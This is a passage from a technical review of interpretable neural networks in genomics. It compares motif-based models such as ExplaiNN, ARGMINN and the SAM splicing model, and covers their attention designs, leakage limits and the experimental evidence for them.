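It is less clear why frozen motifs worked so much better in tiSFM, which beat AI-TAC even without fine-tuning. Novakovsky and colleagues attribute ExplaiNN's weaker result to the many JASPAR profiles for TFs that have no role in immune cells, but tiSFM's collection must have included many of those as well. Another possible cause is the form of the weights. ExplaiNN's frozen filters contained base probabilities minus 0.25. In the first column of the GATA matrix, this gives 0.56 for G and −0.19 for each other base, whereas the log-odds are 1.7 and −2.0. A wrong base therefore lowers the score relatively little, and the filter responds to many poor matches. tiSFM's interaction layer may also compensate for imperfect motifs, since removing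 it reduced accuracy. Neither paper distinguishes between these explanations.

A database can also lack the right motif, and Balcı and colleagues acknowledge that tiSFM could miss signals from unknown motifs. This risk is shrinking. *An expanded codebook of human transcription factor DNA-binding specificity* (2026) describes tests of 332 poorly understood human proteins, which produced motifs for 177 of them. It also lists plausible motifs from other recent work for another 33. Many of the remaining proteins probably do not bind specific sequences.

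Choosing among known motifs may now be the bigger difficulty. *FABIAN-variant 2026*, a tool for predicting the effects of mutations, uses 40,315 motif models for 1,530 human TFs, about 26 each. Vorontsov and colleagues found that a motif's length, base composition and information content predict its performance weakly or not at all, so one cannot pick the best motif by inspection. They also found that combining two to four PWMs for the same TF often predicted its binding much better than the best single PWM, so a design with one filter per protein may miss some information about binding even if the filter is well chosen.

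Supplied motifs can still be enough for good predictions. In *Motif-based models accurately predict cell type-specific distal regulatory elements*, Cornejo-Páramo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted how often each known motif occurs in each regulatory element, ignoring order and spacing, and trained decision trees on the counts. In mouse embryos, the trees assigned 93% of elements to the correct cell type. However, they worked best when the threshold for a motif match was so lenient that matches covered about 83% of all bases. Removing a random tenth of the matches cut sensitivity by more than half. Much of the useful information must therefore lie in weak matches, and it is doubtful whether the named protein binds to most of them.

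A third option is to train each part separately on data for a known protein. Novakovsky and colleagues trained 350 DanQ networks, each on the measured binding of one mouse TF, then froze them and used them as the units of an ExplaiNN model for immune cells. The model was nearly as accurate as AI-TAC and could distinguish closely related TFs. The Pax5 unit was important in B cells, while the units for Pax3 and Pax7, which act in muscle, contributed almost nothing. Irf4 and Irf8 also had different patterns across the lineages. The units are named from experiments rather than by matching similar motifs, but each unit is a black box. A network trained on Pax5 binding may have learned more than the Pax5 motif, including other features of the DNA that is open in the cells used to measure binding.

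## Can the rules by which motifs combine be read from the weights?

ExplaiNN sums the outputs of separate units, so it cannot represent a rule about which motifs belong together, and tiSFM's interaction matrix contains no distances. ARGMINN, a network from the biotechnology company Genentech, is designed to learn rules about both motif combinations and distances, and to keep them readable. In *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024), Alex Tseng and colleagues argue that people can read the motifs from the network's weights and the syntax from its activations on any given sequence. The evidence is better for the motifs than for the syntax.

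### Keeping the filters apart

ARGMINN has a single convolutional layer of 8 to 20 filters, each 8 to 15 bases wide, followed by an ordinary ReLU. It has no wide pooling, which would discard the positions that syntax depends on. Instead, a penalty in the loss discourages different filters from responding to the same bases:

L_overlap = Σᵢ Σ_b Σⱼ A_b(j) · ‖W_a‖ · ‖W_b‖

Here a is the filter with the highest activation at position i, and b runs over all the other filters. The position j runs over every placement of b that overlaps a, and A_b(j) is b's activation there. ‖W_a‖ and ‖W_b‖ are the sums of the absolute weights in the overlapping columns only.

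Suppose two filters are four bases wide, and the absolute weights in each column add up to 3. The first has the highest activation at position 10, so it covers bases 10 to 13. The second has an activation of 2 at position 12, so it covers bases 12 to 15. They share two bases, over which each filter's absolute weights add up to 6, so the pair adds 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 to the penalty. If the second filter's first two columns were all zeros, the pair would add nothing, even though the windows still overlap. Training can lower the penalty by setting the weights in either filter's shared columns to zero, or by stopping the second filter from responding at position 12.

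The full loss is

Loss = L_prediction + λ_o · L_overlap + λ_l · ‖W‖

where the last term adds up the absolute values of all the filter weights and pushes unneeded ones towards zero. Both penalties are off for the first 10 of 40 rounds of training. Over the next 20 rounds, λ_o rises from about 3 to 10,000.

The penalty also works without the rest of ARGMINN. When Tseng and colleagues added it to a standard convolutional network, the network's filters learned distinct, recognisable motifs. The exact strength of the penalty hardly mattered in 100 training runs on simulated data, though those data contained only one motif, that of the TF SPI1.

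The penalty does not stop two filters from each holding one end of a long motif, because the two ends cover different bases. Its inventors acknowledge this gap.

### One query per step

The rest of the network is one to three attention layers. In ordinary self-attention, every position produces a query, which the layer compares with a key from every other position, so a sequence with 491 positions produces about 241,000 scores. ARGMINN instead computes its queries from a single memory vector, so each query produces only one score per position.

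Let x_p be the list of all filter activations at position p, followed by 16 numbers that encode p itself as sines and cosines of different periods. Let m be the memory, a vector of 128 numbers that starts as all ones. Each layer computes

q = W_Q · m

k_p = W_K · x_p and v_p = W_V · x_p

α_p = exp(q · k_p / √d) / Σᵣ exp(q · k_r / √d)

m_new = m + MLP(Σ_p α_p · v_p)

The scores α_p sum to 1 over all positions, and d is the length of the query. The MLP is a small dense network, in which every unit receives every input. Each layer does this with four queries at once, called heads, and the MLP receives the results of all four. After the last layer, a weighted sum of the memory gives the prediction.

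Two features make this easier to follow than ordinary attention. First, keys and values come directly from the filter activations, even in the third layer, so a high score can always be traced to a particular stretch of DNA. Second, the layers work in a definite order. The memory starts out the same for every sequence, so the first layer's queries are also the same for every sequence. Queries can depend on what the network has already found only from the second layer on.

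### One sequence, step by step

Here is an invented example with two layers and one head in each. The protein is REST, the TF with the two-part motif. It switches off neuronal genes in non-neuronal tissues. The sequence is 500 bases long, so a 10-base filter has 491 possible positions. One filter matches the left half-site at position 240. Another matches the right half-site at position 260, which leaves a gap of 10 bases, and also matches a stray copy at position 90.

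| Position | Match | Layer 1: q·k/√d | Layer 1: attention | Layer 2: q·k/√d | Layer 2: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Right half | 0 | 0.00 | 4 | 0.00 |
| 240 | Left half | 10 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 260 | Right half | 0 | 0.00 | 10 | 0.98 |
| Each of the other 488 | None | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

The first query matches left half-sites. Position 240 gets e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 490) = 0.98 of the attention, so the MLP receives almost exactly the values from that position, transforms them in some way and adds the result to the memory. The second query, computed from the new memory, matches right half-sites about 20 positions further on. The stray copy has the correct sequence but is in the wrong place, so it scores only 4. The memory now reflects a complete site, and the prediction is high.

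If the copy at 260 were missing, the stray copy would get only 0.10 of the attention, and the rest would be spread thinly over the other positions. The MLP would then receive an average over many positions, which it can learn to treat as a sign that there is no site.

To locate motifs, Tseng and colleagues take every position with an attention score of at least 0.9 and check which filters are at least as active there as they are on average. They then tabulate the distances between these motifs over many sequences to find the preferred spacings. The procedure needs only one run of the network per sequence, but it can find at most eight positions in each. Each head's scores add up to 1, so only one position per head can reach 0.9, and the network has two layers of four heads.

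### What the theorem promises

Tseng and colleagues prove that every arrangement of motifs definable in first-order logic has some ARGMINN network that recognises it. First-order logic builds statements from "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for every". One such statement is "there is a position with a left half-site, and a right half-site 20 positions later".

The proof rewrites the statement as a list of alternatives, which is always possible because sequences have a finite length. Each alternative names particular motifs at particular positions, such as "a left half-site at 240 and a right half-site at 260", and gets its own attention head. For this example, the head's query in the first layer carries a large negative number for every position except 240, so all the attention falls there. The MLP checks whether the match is strong enough and records the answer in the memory, and the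 next layer checks position 260. An arrangement of k motifs takes k layers.

One corollary is that ExplaiNN cannot recognise every such arrangement. The proof uses the four-motif example from the previous section and assumes that each ExplaiNN unit responds to only one motif.

The network in the proof is much bigger than any the researchers trained. The REST rule above can start at 471 positions in a sequence of 500 bases, so the proof's network needs 471 heads and a memory of about 236,000 numbers. The trained ARGMINN has 4 heads per layer and a memory of 128 numbers. It must use a smaller solution, probably one based on relative positions, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a solution exists at that size.

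The theorem also doesn't cover training, which starts from random weights and makes small changes that reduce the error on a limited set of examples. Training may settle on a rule that fits most of those examples and never reach the correct one. Nagai and colleagues point out that any sufficiently expressive architecture could learn the mapping from sequence to activity with unlimited data. In practice, the architecture matters because it makes some solutions easier to reach than others. A proof that a solution exists therefore gives little reason to prefer ARGMINN to a black box, and experiments have to show whether it is better.

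Expressiveness is also somewhat at odds with legibility, because a network that can represent any arrangement of motifs can probably also represent it in ways nobody can read. In a talk on ARGMINN, *A mechanistically interpretable neural-network architecture for discovery of regulatory genomics*, the team described the aim as limiting the architecture's expressiveness until only interpretable solutions remain.

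### The two halves of REST

In one simulation of REST sites, positive sequences contained both halves of the site, and negative ones contained one half or neither. An additive model with a threshold can separate the two classes. ARGMINN classified 88.3% of sequences correctly, and ExplaiNN classified 85.6% correctly.

The simulation described in the previous section was harder, and ARGMINN scored 90.9% on it while ExplaiNN scored 73.4%. About half of its negatives had both halves in the wrong order or orientation, and many others had two copies of the same half. The difference between the two networks' scores grew from about 3 points to more than 17 when the task depended on arrangement, as the theory predicts. However, every positive sequence in the harder test had a gap of exactly 10 bases between the halves. An ExplaiNN filter about 30 bases wide could have learned the two halves and the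 gap as one long motif, so the result partly reflects the use of short filters.

ARGMINN also learned from real REST binding data. It placed the two halves of the site either next to each other or about 9 to 14 bases apart, in both orientations of the whole site. *Mechanism of REST/NRSF regulation of clustered protocadherin α genes* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) mapped REST binding with ChIP-nexus and found gaps of 2 bases or of 7 to 9, but never of 3 to 6. ARGMINN recovered the two groups of distances but not the exact values. Its filters in this experiment were 8 bases wide, slightly shorter than the half-sites, which might explain some of the difference.

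Laboratory tests support the rule itself. Mouri, Dewey and colleagues (2022), in *Whole-genome functional characterization of RE1 silencers*, placed thousands of REST binding sites next to active enhancers and measured how much each one reduced a reporter gene's activity. Among sites with unusual gaps between their two halves, only those with gaps of 8 or 9 bases reduced activity. Sites with the halves in the wrong order, or facing towards or away from each other, did not. When the researchers shortened the long gaps to the usual 2 bases, the sites reduced activity more strongly.

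REST has less strict requirements for binding than for silencing. Tang and colleagues showed that it can bind a right half-site alone, and *Analysis of REST binding sites with canonical and non-canonical motifs* (Choi and Lee, 2024) found many apparent half-sites in data from 23 binding experiments, though some may be false positives. The simulations count every lone half-site as unbound, so they are cleaner than the real data ARGMINN is applied to.

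### Motifs compared with TF-MoDISco

Tseng and colleagues compared the motifs in ARGMINN's filters with those from other methods on six simulated and five experimental datasets. In the table below, each relevant motif counts once per dataset in which it appears, and an extra pattern is one that matches no relevant motif.

| | ARGMINN | ExplaiNN | TF-MoDISco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant motifs found, simulated data (of 11) | 11 | 11 | 11 |
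| Extra patterns, simulated data | 0 | 13 | 43 |
| Relevant motifs found, experimental data (of 18) | 17 | 15 | 7 |
| Extra patterns, experimental data | 9 | 12 | 99 |

On simulated data, ARGMINN found every motif exactly once, while TF-MoDISco returned between 2 and 22 versions of each. ARGMINN's version was also closer to the true motif in 8 of the 11 cases.

In experimental data, however, the long CTCF motif appeared in two or three ARGMINN filters in each of the four datasets where it was relevant. Either the soft penalty failed to prevent duplicates, or the 15-base filters held different parts of the motif. ARGMINN therefore only tends to learn one filter per motif, and anyone using it still has to check for exceptions.

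TF-MoDISco's poor results on experimental data are weaker evidence about post hoc interpretation in general. It analysed a small standard network with 8 or 20 filters per layer, trained only to separate active from inactive sequences. Avsec and colleagues had found with BPNet that such yes-or-no training makes the extracted binding sites less accurate. TF-MoDISco also processed at most 10,000 high-scoring stretches, compared with 50,000 per TF for BPNet. Counting extra patterns also favours ARGMINN, because an ARGMINN network with 8 filters cannot return more than 8 patterns.

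### Do high attention scores mark binding sites?

On simulated data, where the true positions are known, 91% to 100% of the motifs that ARGMINN marked were real, and it found 59% to 84% of the motifs present. For experimental data, Tseng and colleagues used DNA footprints, short stretches where a bound protein had shielded the DNA from an enzyme, from an independent study. They compared ARGMINN's attention with FIMO, a standard program that slides a PWM along the sequence. The table gives the share of marked positions that overlapped a footprint.

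| Training data | ARGMINN's attention | FIMO with ARGMINN's motifs | FIMO with TF-MoDISco's motifs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF binding, liver cancer cells | 29.1% | 35.5% | 39.9% |
| FOXA binding, liver cancer cells | 19.0% | 20.1% | 15.3% |
| Accessibility, liver cancer cells | 22.9% | 38.6% | 19.6% |
| Accessibility, leukaemia cells | 32.8% | 46.8% | 31.5% |

In all four datasets, a plain scan with ARGMINN's own motifs was more precise than its attention scores. This counts against the claim that attention improves on scanning because it takes context into account. Tseng and colleagues report that attention recovers more true sites than scanning does when both methods are limited to their most confident hits. But on the simpler measure of precision, the filters seem to be the more useful part of the model.

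Every method found less than 4% of the footprints. This low figure partly reflects the test, which used footprints from all the proteins in a cell type and allowed each method at most 10,000 hits. A network trained on CTCF binding would not be expected to mark the sites of other proteins.

### Sequences built to mislead

If a filter holds something other than a motif, one can design DNA that activates the filter without containing the motif. Tseng and colleagues did this to a standard network that recognised SPI1 sites with 88% accuracy. They found the string that most strongly activated each filter, joined these strings into sequences of 500 bases, and made sure that none contained an SPI1 motif. The network's accuracy was 55% on these sequences and 48% on sequences that surrounded real SPI1 motifs with strings that suppressed the filters.

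They give no such figure for ARGMINN. They argue that the attack cannot easily work on it because the string that best activates an SPI1 filter is the SPI1 motif itself. This is plausible for this attack, but someone could search for sequences that exploit the attention layers or the MLPs.

A different test comes closer to such a search. The researchers used Ledidi, a program that edits a sequence to raise a network's prediction, to generate 1,024 sequences for each of three networks. Those designed with ARGMINN contained better SPI1 motifs than those designed with the standard network or ExplaiNN, so raising ARGMINN's prediction tended to improve the real motif.

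### Where the legibility stops

The attention scores show which positions supplied the values but not how those values changed the prediction. In one of the simulated datasets, every positive sequence had an SPI1 motif, and half of the negatives had an SPI1 motif followed by a CTCF motif, so CTCF cancelled the effect of SPI1. A network could give both motifs high attention, and the scores alone would not show that CTCF counts against binding. That information is in the MLPs and the final weighted sum. The easiest way to get it is to delete the CTCF motif and run the network again, which is post hoc interpretation.

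The labelled part is also small. Eight filters of 10 bases have 320 weights, while each attention layer used with them has about 4,800 unlabelled weights, not counting its MLP. A spacing rule is spread across these weights and the sines and cosines that encode position. People learn the rule by tabulating what the network marks in many sequences, much as Avsec and colleagues learned BPNet's rules by testing it on many sequences.

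Tseng and colleagues also used the extracted rules to design new DNA, which they describe as fully interpretable because they know why each sequence should work. They took the 20 most common motif patterns from a network trained on accessibility and built 100 sequences for each. ARGMINN predicted that these would be about as accessible as natural open regions. The much larger network Borzoi and two retrained versions of Enformer, another large network, gave similar predictions. Nobody tested the sequences in cells. Borzoi and one version of Enformer were trained on the same kind of accessibility data as ARGMINN, so they may share some of its errors. The other version of Enformer was retrained on reporter experiments, which measure how strongly short pieces of DNA drive a gene, so its predictions are a more independent check. The design process scrambled only the middle 300 of 500 bases before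 inserting the motifs, so the natural DNA left on both sides might contribute to the predictions.

### Attention in other networks

No independent group seems to have published a replication of ARGMINN, but others have tested how well attention reveals motif interactions in general. *Uncovering motif interactions from convolutional-attention networks for genomics*, an early study on synthetic data, found that attention on single sequences was noisy, with many false interactions, regardless of network design.

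*A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions* (Jabeen and Ben-Hur, 2026) reports a more detailed test. It extends SATORI, a network built to find pairs of cooperating TFs and introduced in *A self-attention model for inferring cooperativity between regulatory features* (Ullah and Ben-Hur, 2021). SATORI uses ordinary self-attention and reports pairs of filters whose attention values are significantly higher in positive sequences than in a background set. The simulated positive sequences contained interacting pairs of motifs 8 to 15 bases apart, and the negative sequences contained motifs from the same collection at least 40 bases apart.

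On the dataset with 60 true pairs, the basic network classified sequences with an AU-ROC of 0.88. Its F1 score for finding the pairs, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect list, was only 0.33. Adding a recurrent layer raised the AU-ROC to 0.96 but the F1 score only to 0.36. Deeper networks also classified better, but the interactions extracted from them were slightly less accurate. A network can therefore use an interaction to make good predictions even when the interaction is hard to identify from its attention scores.

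Jabeen and Ben-Hur removed many false pairs by penalizing the entropy of the attention, which is high when attention is spread over many positions. The penalty lowered classification accuracy in some cases. Filling the filters with known motifs also improved the list of interactions, because errors in matching filters to TFs no longer carried over into the pairs, but it lowered accuracy. ARGMINN's overlap penalty addresses the same weakness in the filters, but its single-query attention works differently, so SATORI's scores cannot be applied to it directly. ARGMINN's own simulations used at most three motifs each, and nobody has yet run it on a benchmark with dozens of interacting pairs.

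Special architecture may also be less necessary than ARGMINN's design implies. A 2025 simulation study, *Under which circumstances do genomic neural networks learn motifs and their interactions?*, covered more than 1,000 arrangements of motifs and several types of network. Most of the networks could model both the motifs and their interactions, whether or not they were designed to be interpretable. Direct inspection and gradient-based analysis found overlapping sets of motifs, but each missed some that the other found.

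## How do splicing models keep information from bypassing their labelled parts?

ARGMINN's labelled filters feed into unlabelled layers, which can use anything the filters pass on, including information unrelated to the labels. Two models of RNA splicing address this problem differently. One simplifies the task enough that a subtraction can compute most of the prediction. The other predicts splicing across whole human genes and limits how much information can pass through its labelled layer.

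### Splicing

Before making a protein from a gene, a cell copies the gene into RNA. A molecular machine called the spliceosome cuts stretches called introns out of the copy and joins the stretches on either side, called exons. Mammalian genes have ten or more introns on average.

Each intron begins at a 5′ splice site and ends at a 3′ splice site. Both kinds of site have recognisable motifs, but the motifs are not enough to identify the real sites. Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved modeling of RNA-binding protein motifs in an interpretable neural model*, trained small networks to find splice sites from these motifs. When they took as many top-scoring positions as there were real sites, they found only 23.5% of the 3′ sites and 26.5% of the 5′ sites.

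Much of the missing information lies in nearby sequence patterns where RNA-binding proteins (RBPs) bind, making a splice site more or less likely to be used. SR proteins bound inside an exon generally promote its inclusion, while hnRNP proteins generally promote skipping, in which the spliceosome removes the exon along with the introns on both sides.

### Hidden information in a named unit

Hidden information is a known problem in concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts and then use them to predict the final answer. For example, a network might predict that a bird has black wings and is medium-sized, then predict the species from these concepts. Researchers call it leakage when a unit named after one concept also carries other information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that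 gets a better score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the unit labelled "young". The unit may still predict youth accurately. Leakage does not make the final predictions worse, so it is hard to notice.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines one form of leakage with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the unit's output and Y the final answer, the unit leaks when

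I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In splicing, C could be whether a certain protein binds at a given position, and Y whether there is a splice site nearby. The unit leaks if its output contains more information about the splice site than the protein's actual binding does. A unit can also leak information about another concept, such as whether a different protein binds.

Even an ordinary PWM can pass on information about sequences that aren't binding sites. The earlier GATA matrix scored CGAT at −6.0 and ATAG at −5.0, so its scores distinguish the two even though neither is a binding site. If dozens of such matrices scored every position, a later network could probably reconstruct the whole sequence from the scores. It could then predict splicing by a rule unrelated to the named proteins.

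*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. Nobody can calculate this for splicing, because nobody knows every place where every protein binds. Designers therefore have to limit leakage in advance or look for indirect signs of it.

### Random exons and one subtraction

Liao, Sudarshan and Regev (2023), in *Deciphering RNA splicing logic with interpretable machine learning*, began by making their own data. Natural exons have different splice sites and different introns around them, and their sequences usually have to encode protein as well. To avoid these complications, the researchers built more than 300,000 artificial genes with three exons each. The middle exon was a random string of 70 bases, and nearly everything else was identical. They put the genes into HeLa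 cells, a standard human cell line, and sequenced the RNA to measure each exon's percent spliced in (PSI):

PSI = inclusion reads / (inclusion reads + skipping reads)

Each gene also had its own 20-base barcode at the end of the third exon, so that the middle exon could be identified even in RNA molecules that had lost it.

The model takes in the exon's sequence, ten fixed bases on either side, and a prediction of how the RNA folds. It has 40 filters that are six bases wide and see only the sequence, and 16 that are 30 bases wide and also see the predicted folding. Liao and colleagues decided before training that half of each kind would be inclusion filters and the other half skipping filters. The strength of filter k at position j is

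s_k(j) = softplus(h_k(j) + β_k(j)), with softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ)

Here h is the usual match score, and β is a trainable adjustment that lets a motif count for more in one part of the exon than in another. Softplus is a smooth relative of ReLU whose output is always positive, so a filter can add only to its own side. The model then subtracts one side from the other:

Δ = (sum of all inclusion strengths) − (sum of all skipping strengths)

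PSI = T(Δ)

T is a small neural network that turns one number into another, so anyone can plot it as a curve. *Inside an interpretable-by-design machine learning model*, an interactive guide to the model by Aragao, Zhu and colleagues, shows two exons that have very different features but the same Δ, −13.9, and therefore the same predicted PSI, 0.15.

This design makes it hard for filters to pass information through a hidden code. A filter can affect the prediction only by adding an amount to one side of the subtraction, and T cannot distinguish one filter's contribution from another's.

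Information could still bypass the short filters, because a 30-base filter can also represent a six-base motif. To prevent this, Liao and colleagues trained the model in three steps. They started with only the short filters and a simple two-parameter curve in place of T. They then added the long filters, when relearning the short motifs would do little to improve the model's fit, and finally T itself. A penalty on the strengths kept the number of active filters low, and another kept β from changing abruptly between neighbouring positions.

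After training, the researchers grouped filters that responded to the same things. Aragao and colleagues count 20 resulting features, nine for inclusion and 11 for skipping, whereas earlier studies had suggested that splicing depends on hundreds. Many of the inclusion filters matched the motifs of SR proteins, and many of the skipping filters matched those of hnRNP proteins. The model predicted splicing about as well as two opaque networks trained on the same data.

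### Stem loops and G-poor stretches

Two of the skipping features were unexpected. One was the stem loop, a structure that forms when RNA folds back on itself. In these stem loops, five to seven bases, mostly G and C, pair with the bases opposite them and leave an unpaired loop at the end. The other was a long stretch with few Gs, which nobody had described before, as far as the researchers knew. Both features reappeared when the researchers changed the random starting weights or split the data differently.

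A stem loop has both a shape and a sequence, and either might cause skipping. To separate the two, Liao and colleagues used compensatory mutations. Suppose a G on one side of the stem pairs with a C on the other. Changing the G to a C breaks the pair, and so does changing the C to a G, but making both changes restores the pair with the letters exchanged. They made four versions of one exon:

| Version | Stem | Measured inclusion |
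|---|---|---|
| Original | Intact | Low |
| First mutation only | Broken | Much higher |
| Second mutation only | Broken | Much higher |
| Both mutations | Restored | About the same as the original |

The model had predicted this pattern, and the same experiment on four other exons gave similar results. If the sequence had been responsible, the double mutant should have differed from the original at least as much as the single mutants did.

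For the G-poor feature, Liao and colleagues changed a single C to a G in the middle of the stretch. Inclusion rose markedly, and it also rose in three other exons. This evidence is somewhat weaker because no second mutation could restore the feature. The new G might also have created or destroyed some other signal. They chose mutations that hardly affected the other filters, but this check covers only features the model had learned.

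Both features might also have been laboratory artefacts, since the enzymes that copy RNA for sequencing can have trouble with strongly folded or unusually unfolded stretches. If so, the experiment would have missed some RNA molecules that included the exon, but the number of skipping reads would not have changed. If cells really skip these exons, skipping reads should rise as inclusion reads fall, and the sequencing data supported this. The reason for the skipping is unknown, but an unidentified protein may recognise the features, or the features may change the physical distance between the splice sites.

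These experiments confirm what the two filters detect in a handful of exons that the researchers chose because the filters responded strongly to them. There is also evidence that the model as a whole applies beyond random exons. After the researchers adjusted one constant for each dataset and rescaled β for exons of other lengths, the model predicted splicing well in several datasets from variants of natural exons and from other cell lines.

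### Whole genes and 79 proteins

A subtraction is enough for Liao and colleagues' artificial genes because their model only has to predict whether the middle exon stays in. In a natural gene, many possible splice sites compete, and each 5′ site has to pair with a 3′ site further along. SAM (Sparse Adjusted Motif), which Gupta and colleagues built for whole genes, combines the evidence with a more complicated network, which could use leaked information.

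SAM has three parts. The first is a set of small networks that score possible splice sites by their motifs. The second, the motif layer, predicts where each of 79 human RNA-binding proteins binds. The third, the Aggregator, takes both sets of scores and predicts which splice sites the cell uses.

Every unit in SAM's motif layer has a name before training begins. The layer starts from a set of matrices, usually about 11 bases long, that other researchers derived from test-tube measurements of which RNAs each protein binds. These matrices work much like PWMs but give relative binding affinities. Unlike Liao and colleagues' model, SAM has no spare filters that could learn a feature such as a stem loop.

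Gupta and colleagues set nearly all of the motif layer's output to zero to keep the Aggregator from reconstructing the sequence. On average, each protein has a nonzero score at only 0.18% of positions. This sparsity is also biologically reasonable, because RBPs bind specific sequences and a cell contains a limited number of copies of each.

*SPARLING* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023) introduced the method, which subtracts a threshold t from each score and then applies ReLU. The software repeatedly resets t so that only the desired fraction of recent scores exceeds it; ordinary training does not adjust t. A network that starts with a very strict threshold gets too little signal to learn from, so SAM starts with 75% of positions active. Each time SAM's accuracy reaches a target, the software multiplies the permitted fraction by 0.75, reaching 0.18% after 21 reductions.

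### How much can still get through?

Consider the output for one protein at one position. It contains two pieces of information, whether there is a site and, if so, how strong it is. If a fraction δ of positions have sites, the first piece carries on average

H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)

bits. The second carries up to η bits, but only where there is a site, which makes δη bits per position. For M proteins, the total is therefore limited to

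information per base ≤ M · [H(δ) + δη]

With δ = 0.0018, H(δ) is about 0.019 bits. The strengths typically carry about 2 bits each, so the limit for 79 proteins is 79 × (0.0190 + 0.0036) = 1.79 bits per base. A base carries 2 bits if all four letters are equally likely. Gupta and colleagues required the total to stay below 1.91 bits so that the layer compresses the sequence, and the total meets this requirement as long as η is less than 2.8.

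Sites are rare for any one protein, but with 79 proteins there is about one site for every seven bases, which leaves little margin for keeping other information out. To measure how much gets through, the researchers trained another network to reconstruct the sequence from the motif layer. It got 59% of the bases right, compared with about 25% for random guessing, and they calculated that this corresponds to 1.16 bits per base.

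The limit therefore prevents the Aggregator from recovering the complete sequence, but it can still recover much of the sequence. The limit also does not ensure that the information it lets through is about protein binding.

Sparsity may also influence what kind of information a layer learns to carry. In one synthetic test in *SPARLING*, a network had to read digits arranged in a circle in a noisy image. Its training data included the correct sequence of digits but not their positions. The network learned to mark where each digit was and to use a separate channel for each kind of digit, with average errors below 10%. With even two or three times as many active positions, it often confused the digits much more.

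The sparse layer did less well on splicing when it had no known motifs to start from. It assigned sites to proteins better than chance but missed more sites than a random baseline did. The accompanying theorem gives conditions under which a network can recover such hidden features, but it assumes that motifs do not overlap, and the binding sites of RBPs often do. Sparsity therefore seems to need known motifs to work for splicing.

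### Letting the motifs change

With the original motifs frozen, SAM identified 67.2% of splice sites correctly. But a protein may bind differently in a cell, where it has partners and chemical modifications, than in a test tube, so Gupta and colleagues let the motifs change during training. In ExplaiNN, the same step left more than a third of the filters unrecognisable. SAM therefore strictly limits which sites an adjusted motif can select.

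For each protein, the original motif first selects twice as many candidate sites as the final layer will allow. A small convolutional network, which sees 21 bases around each position, then raises or lowers the candidates' scores, and the best half survive. Here is a simplified, invented example with four candidates and two final sites:

| Position | Original score | Candidate? | Adjustment | New score | Final site? |
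|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Yes | −4 | 5 | No |
| 2 | 8 | Yes | +1 | 9 | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | Yes | +2 | 8 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | Yes | −1 | 4 | No |
| 5 | 3 | No | +20 | 0 | No |

Position 5 cannot become a site, no matter how large its adjustment is. In general, the adjusted motif's top 1,000 sites must be among the original motif's top 2,000.

The rule also lowers the limit on hidden information. Once the original motif has fixed the candidates, the small network controls only which half survive and how strong the survivors are. Selecting the survivors takes at most one bit per candidate, and setting their strength takes about two bits per survivor. For 79 proteins, the limit is therefore 79 × (0.0036 × 1 + 0.0018 × 2) = 0.57 bits per base, about a third of the general limit.

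The adjusted motifs look much like the originals and predicted the test-tube data slightly better, by 0.11% on average. They improved splicing predictions much more. In tests that used a quicker training method, accuracy rose from 65.3% with the original motifs to 78.6% with the adjusted ones. The larger network alone did not produce this gain. Gupta and colleagues trained motif networks of the same design on the test-tube data and then froze them. These networks predicted test-tube binding better than the original motifs did, but splicing accuracy with them was only 64.1%.

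The improvement must therefore come from training on splicing itself. The adjusted motifs may reflect how the proteins bind in cells, or they may pass other useful information to the Aggregator.

### The module swap

Gupta and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by feeding the adjusted motifs to an Aggregator trained only with the originals. If the adjusted motifs encoded hidden information, this Aggregator could not have learned to decode it, so accuracy should fall or at best stay the same.

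The two sets of motifs had strengths on different scales, so the researchers first replaced every nonzero score with 1. They retrained the original Aggregator on these binary scores for the original motifs, then swapped in the adjusted motifs. Accuracy rose from about 68% to about 71%, so at least some of the improvement does not depend on a private code.

But the swap preserved only about 3 points of the improvement, which was around 13 points in the quick-training comparison. Removing the strengths explains little of the shortfall, since it lowered performance by only 1.2 to 2.9 points when the adjusted motifs kept their own Aggregator. Most of the gain seems to require an Aggregator trained together with the adjusted motifs. The experiment cannot show whether such an Aggregator learned to rely more heavily on better motifs, which would be harmless, or learned a code.

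This test would not detect another kind of leakage. An Aggregator trained on the original motifs will learn that the sites of certain proteins, such as TRA2A, favour exons. If the adjusted TRA2A motif kept candidate sites wherever the surrounding bases looked like part of an exon, predictions would improve even with the original Aggregator, whether or not TRA2A binds there. Ruling this out requires separate data on where the proteins bind.

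### Independent data

The most direct evidence comes from eCLIP, an experiment that attaches proteins to the RNA they are touching in living cells and then locates the attachment sites. Gupta and colleagues had suitable eCLIP data for 18 of their proteins and had not used any of it to train SAM. They compared how often predicted sites fell in the regions where eCLIP detected binding with how often they fell in randomly placed regions of the same RNA.

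eCLIP detects binding in exons more readily than in introns, so motifs that merely marked exons would seem to predict binding better. To prevent this, the researchers analysed exons and introns separately. They also trained motif networks directly on eCLIP data to estimate how much improvement was possible. The adjusted motifs achieved about 50% of that improvement in exons but only about 10% in introns. So training on splicing does seem to have taught the motifs something about real binding, at least in exons.

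A second test used an earlier experiment on random sequences placed between two alternative splice sites. Depending on which site the cell uses, the sequence ends up in the exon or the intron. The researchers used the original motifs to estimate whether each protein favours exon or intron. Sequences where only the adjusted motif found a site tended to show the protein's expected effect more strongly than sequences where only the original did, for both 5′ sites (p < 0.05) and 3′ sites (p < 0.0001). The networks trained on test-tube data had no such advantage. But this experiment measures splicing, so the adjusted motifs would also do well if they picked sequences that affect splicing for some other reason.

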